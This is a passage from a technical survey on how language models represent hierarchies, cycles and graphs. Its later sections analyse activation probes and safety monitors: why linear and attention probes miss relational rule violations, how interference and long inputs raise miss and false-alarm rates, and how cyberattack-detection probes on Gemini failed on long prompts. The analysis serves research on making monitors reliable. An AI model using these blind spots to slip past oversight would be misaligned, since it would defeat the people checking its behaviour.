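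When maps from one domain were applied to another in Llama 3.1 8B, reading accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but interventions became far less successful and almost never worked for some pairs.

This is an inner-product readout, as in the earlier theorems. The parent's score is the inner product of the child's activation with a linear function of the parent's activation, and the rank of the inverse map limits how many dimensions the score uses. The best results came from ranks of about 150 to 250, in models with 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. Inner products can represent ancestry in any tree with only three dimensions, far fewer than these ranks. Gokhale and colleagues used 152 dimensions to represent all of WordNet, which is about the same. The models seem to use a small part of their width, but the results give no evidence that they use the most compact arrangement, whose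 tiny margins would be hard to maintain.

In Sakata and colleagues' projections, items cluster by branch and vary with depth within each branch. This pattern is consistent with a sum of edge vectors but also with many other layouts, and they did not measure whether distances match the tree. On a topological measure, the shapes of the five hierarchies differed from each other by 1.88 on average, compared with 4.87 from those of random nouns in ordinary text. This supports a common organisation across domains but does not identify the embedding.

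### A hierarchy from word counts

A model might acquire this geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart start from the observation that words close together in a taxonomy tend to occur near each other in text. If *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together and *Pᵢ* and *Pⱼ* are their separate probabilities, they measure association by

*Mᵢⱼ* = (*Pᵢⱼ* − *PᵢPⱼ*) / (½(*Pᵢⱼ* + *PᵢPⱼ*)),

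which is zero for words that occur together only as often as chance predicts. In English Wikipedia, the average association between two words *t* steps apart in WordNet was close to 1.967·exp(−1.235*t*), so each extra step reduced it by about 71%.

These counts largely determine the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words around it. The vectors' inner products approximate the table *M*, and their main directions are the eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a value to every word, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the words' squared coordinates along that direction.

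Nava and Wyart prove the form of these patterns for a complete binary tree in which association is positive and falls with distance. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all distances unchanged, so we can choose eigenvectors of two kinds. Some depend only on a word's depth, and the others contrast the two branches below one node and are zero everywhere else. The table for a split near the top of the tree contains the table for a lower split as its corner, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric table is never smaller than that of such a corner. So the main split at a higher node is at least as strong as the main split at a lower one.

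Suppose we add flower and tree below plant in the small organism taxonomy. With the fitted curve, the strongest pattern has the same sign for all seven words and an eigenvalue of about 3.5. The split between plants and animals comes next, at 2.7, followed by flower versus tree and bird versus fish, at 1.8 each.

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting concepts. In both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, the leading directions matched the predicted ones much better than with shuffled words, even within a single tree. The match in Gemma's unembedding vectors held with and without whitening. The match was much weaker, though still above the shuffled baselines, for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. For these activations, they used single words as prompts and did not search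 for the layer with the strongest match.

The theory also reproduces Park and colleagues' result. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone, estimated concept vectors in the same way, and again found that the step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the parent. This result depends on averaging over many words. For the single words "animal" and "bird", the fitted curve gives a cosine of about −0.6 between the vector for "animal" and the step from "animal" to "bird". Concept vectors in these models are therefore nearly orthogonal, but this is not evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

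### Distances that level off

Word counts predict a different geometry from the exact squared-distance embedding. If inner products follow the fitted curve, the squared distance between two words *t* steps apart is

2 × 1.967 × (1 − exp(−1.235*t*)).

The table compares this with an exact squared-distance embedding on the same scale.

| Steps in the taxonomy | Squared distance from word counts | Exact squared-distance embedding |
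|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 3.84 | 8.37 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 11.16 |
| 6 | 3.93 | 16.74 |

The distances are in the correct order, so a method that uses only their order could still recover the tree. But the squared distances level off, so words four steps apart in the tree are almost as far apart as words six steps apart. For a tree whose longest path has six steps, the distortion of squared distances is about 4.3. A little noise would hide the differences between distant pairs, but close relatives would still be easy to identify.

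The coarse-to-fine pattern is consistent with both geometries, because the proof works for any positive association that falls with distance. When Nava and Wyart replaced the exponential curve with a power law, the observed directions still matched the power law better than the shuffled baselines did. Their experiments therefore support a hierarchy in which near relatives are closer, but do not show that each step adds the same squared distance.

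The measured table *M* does not fit exactly in Euclidean space because some of its eigenvalues are negative. A negative eigenvalue would require some weighted sum of word vectors to have a negative squared length, which is impossible for real vectors. Nava and Wyart therefore discard the part of *M* with negative eigenvalues. They also keep only the 2,048 largest positive eigenvalues, to match Gemma's width, which removes the weakest of the patterns that would have fitted.

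The discarded negative part must come from where real word counts depart from the fitted curve, such as two words that occur together unusually often for their place in the taxonomy. The curve itself cannot produce it, because tree distances are of negative type and, by another theorem of Schoenberg's, a table of their exponentials exp(−β*t*) therefore has no negative eigenvalues. After the truncation, average association still falls steadily with taxonomic distance, so the general trend survives, but the average does not show how much the truncation changes individual pairs.

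### Tree size and the dimension limit

Most of these experiments used trees small enough for an exact squared-distance embedding to fit in the model's activations. The only experiment with a larger tree did not measure distances.

| Study | Nodes in the largest tree tested | Dimensions available | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | about 50 | 768 or 1,024 | Order of distances |
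| Park and colleagues | over 900 | 2,048 in Gemma-2B | Angles between concept vectors |
| Sakata and colleagues | about 25,000 | 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B | Parent at each level |
| Nava and Wyart | 15 | 2,048 | Main directions |

The exact embedding of a 50-word sentence needs 49 dimensions. Hewitt and Manning found that parsing accuracy stopped improving once the probe's output had 64 or 128 dimensions, so even the compressed space was large enough for any one sentence.

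Park and colleagues' theory also has a dimension limit. Suppose *m* categories have no words in common, and each category's vector gives its own words a positive score and all other words zero. For one word from each category, the table of scores is positive on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so its rank is *m* and the model needs at least *m* dimensions. About 900 concepts stay within the limit set by Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, but the 82,000 in WordNet's noun hierarchy include far too many separate categories for all these scores to be exact.

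The location tree in Sakata and colleagues' study has about six times as many nodes as Llama 3.1 8B has dimensions, so the model has too few dimensions for an exact squared-distance embedding of the tree. But nearly all the nodes are places at the bottom of the tree, and the readout had to choose among at most 168 parents at each level. With random edge vectors, about 670 dimensions are enough for every node in a tree of that size and depth to have a linear probe.

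Approximate distances would also fit easily in 4,096 dimensions. The tree has four levels below its root, so two places are at most eight steps apart. With random edge vectors, the squared distance between places that far apart would typically be off by only 0.18 of a step. To detect a dimension limit in a trained model, an experiment would have to measure distances across a much deeper tree, or in a much narrower layer, and compare the errors with those of random edge vectors.

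## What geometry do language models use for cycles, maps and causal graphs?

The best-known structure in language models that takes more than one direction to represent is a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open-weight models, arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. To find these circles, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, then plotted the part of each activation that a single group accounted for. The circle usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction measured the strength of the concept, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

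At least two models also use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B got 125 and 31 right. The researchers moved the starting day or month to a different point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 10 of the month questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

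### What a circle preserves

If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius *r*, the squared distance between two months *k* steps apart is 4*r*² sin²(15° × *k*). In the table, the distance between neighbouring months is scaled to 1.

| Steps between months | Plain distance on the circle | Squared distance on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 7.46 |
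| 4 | 3.35 | 11.20 |
| 5 | 3.73 | 13.93 |
| 6 | 3.86 | 14.93 |

The plain and squared distances between two months both rise with every step between them, so the circle preserves the order of the distances. Neither matches the number of steps, because the straight line between two months cuts across the circle. Plain distances are too short and squared distances are too long.

The exact squared-distance embedding of the months also contains a circle. Its six dimensions split into three planes, in which the months go around once, three times and five times per year. The first plane accounts for 83% of the total variation, the second for 11% and the third for 6%. A plot of the two main directions would therefore show a perfect circle even if the squared distances between activations matched hop distance exactly.

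The circles in language models extend beyond the plane. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral 7B's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that the rings bend noticeably in the third. They also proved that lengths along such a curve are proportional to distances in the concept itself if, for nearby values of the concept, the cosine between two activations is a smooth decreasing function of the squared distance between the values.

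To test this, they took embeddings of calendar dates from an OpenAI text-embedding model, reduced them to three dimensions and measured the shortest routes through neighbouring points. Route length correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, while the cosine stopped tracking the number of days for dates far apart. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but the spacing was logarithmic, with recent years further apart. Hop distance can therefore be recovered from a curve even when straight-line distance is wrong, but adding up many short steps is a much more complicated readout than a linear probe or a squared distance.

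### Why months form a ring

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the ring to word counts, much as Nava and Wyart did for hierarchies. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. In a table of these associations, each row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always waves around the year. Two of these waves, each with one peak per year and offset by a quarter of a cycle, place the months on a circle.

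Karkada and colleagues found that the shape persists even when they remove every sentence that contains two months. They prove that this happens when a hidden variable, such as the season, controls how often words occur together, because the months' associations with other words then carry the same information.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from cycles to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere. It also describes saddle-shaped rings, like the edge of a Pringle, which arise when waves with two peaks per cycle are added to the circle. The exact squared-distance embedding of the months contains only waves with one, three and five peaks. The squared distances between months on a saddle-shaped ring would therefore not match hop distances, even if we counted all the ring's dimensions.

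Researchers disagree about whether points between two days on the weekday ring represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that the activation for Monday lay closer to Sunday's in "very early on Monday" and closer to Tuesday's in "very late on Monday". *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested how sensitive models are to small changes around the ring and which parts of it activations occupy. It found little evidence that the arcs between days encode intermediate states, and describes the geometry as seven separate spokes. Both descriptions fit the hop distances, which involve only the seven days.

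Models also use curved features for some concepts unrelated to the calendar. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists curves for a character's position in a line of text and curved surfaces for colours in image models. These structures have natural low-dimensional shapes, so they do not test whether a model can represent a graph that has no exact embedding.

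### Maps and other relational graphs

Spatial layouts also have a natural shape. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and compared the vectors for opposite relations. At layer 24, on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, left and right scored 0.96, above and below 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. After projection onto a few main directions, all three pairs scored about 0.98 or higher. The model therefore has a small subspace that resembles ordinary space, but the activations also differ in many other ways.

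Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the limits directly in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They described small graphs to Llama 3 8B in randomly ordered sentences, then listed the entities again and read the activations at those final mentions. The graphs covered five domains: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, people who follow or help each other, family trees, and metro maps.

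Their probe builds on the structural probe. The distance ‖*B*(*x* − *y*)‖ should again rise with the number of hops, and the direction of *B*(*x* − *y*) should also indicate the type of relation, such as "left of" or "mother of". On new graphs, the rank correlation peaked in the middle layers, at about 0.80 for distance and 0.50 to 0.70 for relation type. In a model with random weights, both were close to zero.

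Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that the probe's directions affected the model's answers. Adding a relation's vector to the activation of the correct answer made that answer more likely, and subtracting the vector made it less likely. Errors in relation type predicted which questions the model would have difficulty with, but errors in distance did not. Distance, the part of the code that the embedding theorems describe, is therefore less closely linked to the model's behaviour than relation type is.

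Two results might look like geometric limits. Relation-type scores were lower for metro maps than for other domains, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the maps' "non-Euclidean" structure. Scores also fell as graphs grew, and adding two entities cut the relation-type score by more than half for metro maps and for the social graphs of who follows or helps whom.

However, "non-Euclidean" here means that a graph does not fit their code, in which every relation of the same type must point in the same direction. Many such graphs still have exact squared-distance embeddings. For example, two metro lines that cross at one station form a tree, and every tree has such an embedding. A household of two parents and any number of children also has one if every pair of siblings shares an edge, as the "brother of" and "sister of" relations provide. We can place the children one unit from each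 other, the parents √2 apart, and every parent one unit from every child. Households that join at a single person also have exact embeddings, because each household can have its own perpendicular dimensions.

Conversely, the domains that Diego-Simón and colleagues call Euclidean do not always match hop distance under their code. Suppose five objects form a C on a grid, with the middle of the open side empty. The two ends are four hops apart around the C and the two corners are only two hops apart, but the straight-line distance is the same for both pairs.

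The social graphs are the strongest evidence against a geometric explanation for the fall. They came from the same random procedure as the spatial layouts, so both domains had the same kinds of graph, yet relation-type scores fell much more steeply for the social graphs. The difference must come from the content or wording. For instance, "left of" and "above" combine into a consistent picture, unlike "follows" and "helps". Larger graphs also require longer descriptions and have many more possible arrangements, so difficulty alone could explain the fall for metro maps too.

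### Rank correlation cannot detect a bad fit

A more basic problem with the scoring method is that, with enough dimensions, any graph can be placed so that all its hop distances are in exactly the right order. Adding the same constant *s* to the hop distance between every pair of different nodes changes Schoenberg's sum Σ*cᵢcⱼd*(*i*, *j*) by −(*s*/2)Σ*cᵢ*². If *s* is large enough, the sum is never positive, so points exist whose squared distances are exactly the hop distances plus *s*. The distances between these points are in the same order as the original hop distances.

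Such a placement needs at most one dimension fewer than the number of nodes. The graphs in the Polar Probe study drew on 13 names at a time, so 12 dimensions would be enough, and the probe had 512. A rank correlation below 1 is therefore not proof that a graph has no exact embedding.

### Reasoning graphs

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) studied directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), the usual form of causal graphs. Their graphs represent reasoning instead of causes, with each node a premise or a conclusion and an edge from each premise to the conclusion it supports. For ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, the graphs come from the supplied proofs. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5 mini extracted them from worked answers. For TACO, a set of programming problems, Zhong and colleagues derived them from the dependencies in Python solutions.

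They gave Qwen3 models the problem and one statement at a time, and averaged the activations over that statement. They then trained three probes:

| Probe | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | *z* | How far along the reasoning a statement lies |
| Distance | \|*z* − *z*′\|, coordinate by coordinate | Length of the longest directed path between two statements |
| Adjacency | \|*z* − *z*′\|, coordinate by coordinate | Whether an edge joins two statements |

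In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25. They clearly outperformed baselines that used the statement without the problem, used only word counts, or were trained on shuffled labels. The first two baselines were somewhat stronger on GSM8K, where a statement's wording reveals more about its role.

To rebuild a graph, Zhong and colleagues linked pairs of statements that the probes predicted to be close and adjacent, and directed each edge from the shallower statement to the deeper one. In one example, the method recovered five of six correct edges using layer 22. Across the test set, it found true edges more reliably than it avoided false ones. Much of the structure may come from depth alone, because 90% of the ProofWriter pairs one level apart in their adjacency analysis shared an edge, compared with 8 to 11% of pairs further apart.

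As Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning on ProofWriter, the rebuilt graphs became more accurate in attempts that ended in a correct answer, but stayed about the same in the others. Zhong and colleagues then slightly changed the activations of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to move the probes' outputs towards the true graph. They gave the model three new attempts at each of 121 problems it had originally got wrong. Without intervention, 47 of the 363 attempts succeeded, compared with 73 when they intervened three times per attempt. The interventions had almost no effect on problems the model had originally got right.

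This suggests that the probes detect something that matters for reasoning. But the intervention used the correct graph, which a user would not have for a new problem. The reported comparison was with no steering, not with equally strong steering towards a wrong graph. Steering was also tested only on ProofWriter.

The distance probe cannot test the embedding limits, partly because it excludes pairs of nodes with no directed path between them. In a graph of two diseases with three shared symptoms, this removes the pair of diseases and every pair of symptoms, which are the pairs that make an exact squared-distance embedding impossible. Only the six edges between diseases and symptoms remain, and a single coordinate fits them, with the diseases at 0 and the symptoms at 1.

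Second, the absolute differences are not linear in the activations, and the probe can give them negative weights. Suppose one coordinate is 1 only for item *i*, another is 1 only for item *j*, and a third is 1 only for those two items. Adding the first two absolute differences and subtracting the third gives 2 for the pair (*i*, *j*) and 0 for every other pair. With enough coordinates of this kind, the probe can reproduce any table of distances, including those that violate Schoenberg's inequality.

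### Causal direction without the right answer

A model can also answer a causal question incorrectly even when its activations contain the correct answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 questions whose stories contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on ordinary causal questions and applied it to the activation at the end of each prompt. Across eight models, the probe found the answer the story supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were correct only 35 to 52.5% of the time.

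Qwen2.5-7B got 26% of these questions right when asked for a yes or no, but 99% when it had to choose between an arrow from the first variable to the second and the reverse arrow. Moving the activation along the probe's direction did not reliably change the yes-or-no answers. Copying a whole late-layer activation from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the 42 questions the model had got wrong.

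Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels are partly confounded with question format. A probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% on others. The study also concerns one relation between two named variables, which a single direction can represent, so it does not show how a model represents a causal graph. It does show that wrong answers about a graph do not prove that the graph is missing from the activations.

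### Graphs learned from context

A model can also learn a graph from examples within a prompt. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) assigned sixteen unrelated words to the nodes of a graph, either a four-by-four grid or a ring, and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk over it, a sequence in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. When the prompt mixed walks from both graphs, the two layouts appeared in perpendicular subspaces of the averaged activations.

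Interventions suggest that the model uses this information. Copying the final activation at layer 30 from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, or the reverse, moved the model's preference for the next word 99% of the way to the other graph. Adding a grid-minus-ring vector moved it 45% of the way, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably combines some representation of the whole graph with simple copying of word pairs it has already seen.

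The distances between words match the ring less well than the pictures suggest. Kowalyshyn and colleagues computed an energy that measures how far apart neighbouring words are relative to the overall spread. It rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the prompt grew longer and the ring became easier to see. A regular sixteen-sided polygon would score 0.08, an exact squared-distance embedding of the ring 0.25, and sixteen equally distant points 1.07. Most of the variation between the words therefore has little to do with the ring.

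Both graphs have exact squared-distance embeddings, the grid in six dimensions and the ring in eight, so the experiment could not reveal a failure to embed.

### An experiment with matched graphs

None of these studies shows a model failing because a structure has no exact embedding. To show this, an experiment would need to compare two graphs that are otherwise equally hard to learn, only one of which is of negative type.

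In one suitable pair, each graph has sixteen nodes. The first graph is a four-dimensional cube, in which each item has or lacks each of four attributes and an edge joins items that differ in one. In this graph, each item with exactly two attributes has edges to the two single-attribute items whose attribute it shares. To make the second graph, we replace these edges with edges to the other two single-attribute items. The result is called the Hoffman graph.

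| Property | Cube | Hoffman graph |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 32 | 32 |
| Neighbours of each node | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs two hops apart | 48 | 52 |
| Pairs three hops apart | 32 | 32 |
| Pairs four hops apart | 8 | 4 |
| Least distortion of squared distances | 1 | about 1.25 |

The two graphs also have the same number of closed walks of every length, so random walks on them return to their starting points equally often on average. But in the Hoffman graph, the item with only the first attribute and the item with every attribute except the first share three neighbours. These five nodes have the same hop distances as two diseases and their three shared symptoms, so the graph has no exact squared-distance embedding.

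The experiment could use random walks over sixteen words, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues did, with many assignments of words to nodes. After each walk, the model would predict the next word and then say how many steps separate two given words. Predicting the next word requires only a list of each word's neighbours, so this task would test whether the model learns the neighbours equally well in both graphs. If it did, but counted steps less accurately on the Hoffman graph, geometry would be a plausible cause. This explanation would be more plausible if the errors were concentrated in the pairs that the best possible placement distorts most.

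As with a single taxonomy, a matrix *B* fitted to the same sixteen words could match the cube's distances perfectly even if the activations were random, but no matrix could match the Hoffman graph's. The difference in fit would follow from Schoenberg's theorem, whatever the model had learned. To test the activations themselves, researchers should fit *B* on other graphs with other words and compare actual squared distances, not their order.

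A negative result would not rule out limits for larger graphs. In the best placement of the Hoffman graph, squared distances still fall into separate ranges for pairs one, two, three and four hops apart, so a model could use this geometry and answer every question correctly. Large expanders force much more distortion, but an embeddable graph with the same size, number of neighbours and hop distances as an expander would be harder to find.

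## What do the limits mean for probes and activation monitoring?

By Cover's count, when there are fewer items than dimensions and the activations are in general position, a linear probe can fit even random labels. Its accuracy on the items used to fit it is then no evidence about what the network represents. This is proved, and it extends to readouts for pairs. Suppose *n* items have linearly independent activations, which form the columns of a matrix *X*, and let *T* be any table of answers about pairs of items. Some matrix *X*⁺ satisfies *X*⁺*X* = *I*, so if *M* = (*X*⁺)ᵀ*TX*⁺, then *X*ᵀ*MX* = *T*. A readout that scores pairs by *x*ᵀ*My* can therefore reproduce any relation among the items, even an invented one.

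Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, but a probe can still memorise whatever the old and new examples share. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the word. They called the gap between accuracy on real and random labels the probe's selectivity.

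| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent, inner product | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent, network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

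The larger network gained 0.1 points on real parts of speech and more than 20 on random ones. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The two tasks in the table are not directly comparable because the random version of the parent task has only three possible rules: a word points to itself, to the first word or to the last.

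A control has to match the shortcut it is meant to expose. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's random labels make "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the ideal probe is a pure memoriser and the task no longer resembles language. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a closer match. Its probes separate successful from failed states at different positions, and one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

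Testing a probe on random labels can expose memorisation, but not whether the probe reads some other property that usually accompanies the right one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) checked seven public benchmarks for detecting breaches of written rules. On one of them, a model that only counted words, without access to the rule, reached an AUROC of 0.982. They judged that four of the seven could not test a probe at all.

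Holding out whole parts of the structure is a stronger test. For a taxonomy, that means fitting the probe on some branches and testing it on others, as Sakata and colleagues did. A monitor should also be tested on new topics and personas, because preference probes transferred only partly between personas.

### Readable but not used

Even a well-controlled probe may read information that the model ignores, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured both readability and use during the training of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. A linear probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 by training step 1,000 at every size. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four of the other five, all early in training,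 it made the answers worse. The probe was already nearly perfect when the largest model's answers were close to guessing, at 0.524, so it may have detected something in the wording of the prompts that even a barely trained network passes along.

Information can also be useful for training and for a probe at different times. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve linguistic concepts through the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity usually rose steadily, but the sensitivity of the training loss to the same directions often peaked early and then fell, or peaked several times.

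Ablating a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information it carries, because other directions may carry that information too (*Refit the Probe*, 2026).

A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the information it reads. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations, but steering along them did not correct the errors in any of the seven models. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations about as well as the probes or better. The probe's main advantage was that it could flag a hallucination before the model wrote anything. A probe for unused information is probably more fragile, because the model's behaviour doesn't depend on that information staying where it is, though none of these studies tested this.

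### What a failed probe shows

A failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. In the exclusive-or example, the four activations determine whether an answer is wrong, yet no hyperplane separates the wrong answers from the right ones. The *k*² theorem likewise limits what linear probes can read without limiting what an activation can hold. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) proves that if at most *k* concepts are active at once, 2*k* coordinates can carry whether each pair of concepts is present, with one threshold unit per pair to read the answer. The number of coordinates does not depend on the total number of concepts.

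A language model might use information packed this densely. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out the iterative methods that recover concepts linear probes cannot, but whether trained models do this is an open question.

A linear probe can also fail because of how it was built. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes on nine public datasets using Gemma-2 9B activations. On a virtue ethics test, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.67, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work, which is also linear, reached 0.99.

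When a linear probe fails, it is sensible to try a non-linear one, but sometimes that fails too. In *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored 0.560 on one internal variable of a small transformer, and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525. This makes it less likely that the first probe failed because it was linear, but the variable could still be encoded in a way that neither probe detects.

### Questions about two items

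Many questions that a monitor should answer are about relations, such as which instruction the model was following when it deleted a file, which step of a plan caused harm, or whether a rule allows certain conduct. A linear probe gives one score for one activation, so it can answer such a question only if the model has already computed the answer and stored it in that activation.

Suppose a company's data policy contains one of two rules, and an employee does one of two things:

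| | Deletes the data after 30 days | Keeps the data for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | allowed | violation |
| Rule: keep for at least a year | violation | allowed |

If the activation is the sum of one vector for the rule and one for the conduct, this is the exclusive-or problem again, and no linear probe can separate the violations from the allowed cases. A probe also ranks them no better than guessing. Its score for each case is a rule part plus a conduct part, so the two violations' scores have the same midpoint as the two allowed cases' scores, and one pair lies inside the other or coincides with it. A violation therefore outranks an allowed case in half the comparisons, counting ties as half, and the AUROC is 0.5 at any width. The proof covers only activations that are sums. If the network adds a further direction for "the conduct breaks the rule", one linear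 probe can separate the cases.

Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark with this crossed design, in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer. They also deleted, shuffled and replaced the rules in existing tests. Detection accuracy stayed the same for their activation probe and for every guard model they tried. Guard models are separate language models trained to classify text, and some never receive the rule, so they could not have responded to it. One that does receive it correctly identified the position of the governing clause 91 to 95% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when that clause was replaced by a permissive one.

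The geometry predicts this result for a linear probe on summed activations, but it cannot fully explain it, because guard models also failed and they are deep non-linear networks. If the scenario alone usually predicts the label in the training data, any detector can fit most of that data without learning the rule. Step-by-step reasoning did respond to the rule, as we would expect if the model has to compute the relation before any detector can read it.

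Monitors that combine many tokens have limits of their own. A common design is the attention probe, which takes a weighted average of token scores, with weights that also depend on the tokens. With one attention head, the monitor raises an alarm when

Σ *e*^(*qⱼ*)*vⱼ* / Σ *e*^(*qⱼ*) > *t*,

where *qⱼ* and *vⱼ* depend only on token *j*. Multiplying out gives Σ *e*^(*qⱼ*)(*vⱼ* − *t*) > 0, which is again a sum with one part per token. If one token's activation describes only the rule and another's only the conduct, this monitor therefore cannot solve the crossed example, however complicated the functions behind *qⱼ* and *vⱼ* are. Two heads that each take a maximum over tokens can solve it. So can a quadratic score *z*ᵀ*Wz* on the average activation *z*, because it expands into a sum of inner-product readouts over all pairs of tokens.

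These results assume that each token describes only its own item. In a transformer, later tokens receive information from earlier ones, so the activations at the tokens describing the conduct may already reflect the rule.

### A worked example of interference

Interference grows with the number of active concepts. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 gives each concept a random direction of length 1, and an activation is the sum of the directions of *k* active concepts. In Vompa's analysis, the probe for an absent concept reads zero plus interference with a standard deviation of about √(*k*/4,096). The probe for a present concept reads 1 plus interference from the other *k* − 1 concepts. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a probe reads above 0.5.

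| Active concepts | Standard deviation of interference | False alarms | Misses if activations have a fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | below one in a billion | below one in a billion |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 97% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 99.9% |

A monitor would look perfect when tested on inputs with 25 active concepts but would flag one in eighteen harmless activations on inputs with 400. Misses rise at almost the same rate as false alarms. Other noise increases both kinds of error because the variances add. With 100 active concepts, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises false alarms from 0.07% to 0.35%.

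The last column covers models that rescale activations to a fixed length, with the length chosen here so that a present concept's reading is 1 when 25 concepts are active. Each concept's share of the activation shrinks as more become active, so the reading falls to 0.5 with 100 active and 0.25 with 400, while the interference stays at 0.08. The monitor then misses nearly everything and raises almost no false alarms. Rescaling does not change the ratio of signal to interference, so adjusting the threshold for each *k* would restore the error rates in the third column.

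The arithmetic follows from the model, but applying it to real monitors is an inference. Trained networks do not use random directions, and an activation in a long document need not contain more active concepts than one in a short one. *The Ball and the Box* adds that such calculations average over sets of concepts chosen independently of their directions, so a low average error rate does not guarantee the same rate on every kind of input.

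Long inputs also cause more false alarms simply because they contain more tokens, even if interference in each activation stays the same. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever any token exceeds the threshold, and each harmless token has an independent one in 100,000 chance of doing so, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers it about 1% of the time. A harmless text of a million tokens almost always triggers it.

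### Monitors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that now run in Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, chose thresholds on separate validation data, and tested on prompts that included long ones, many close to a million tokens.

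| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, highest window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
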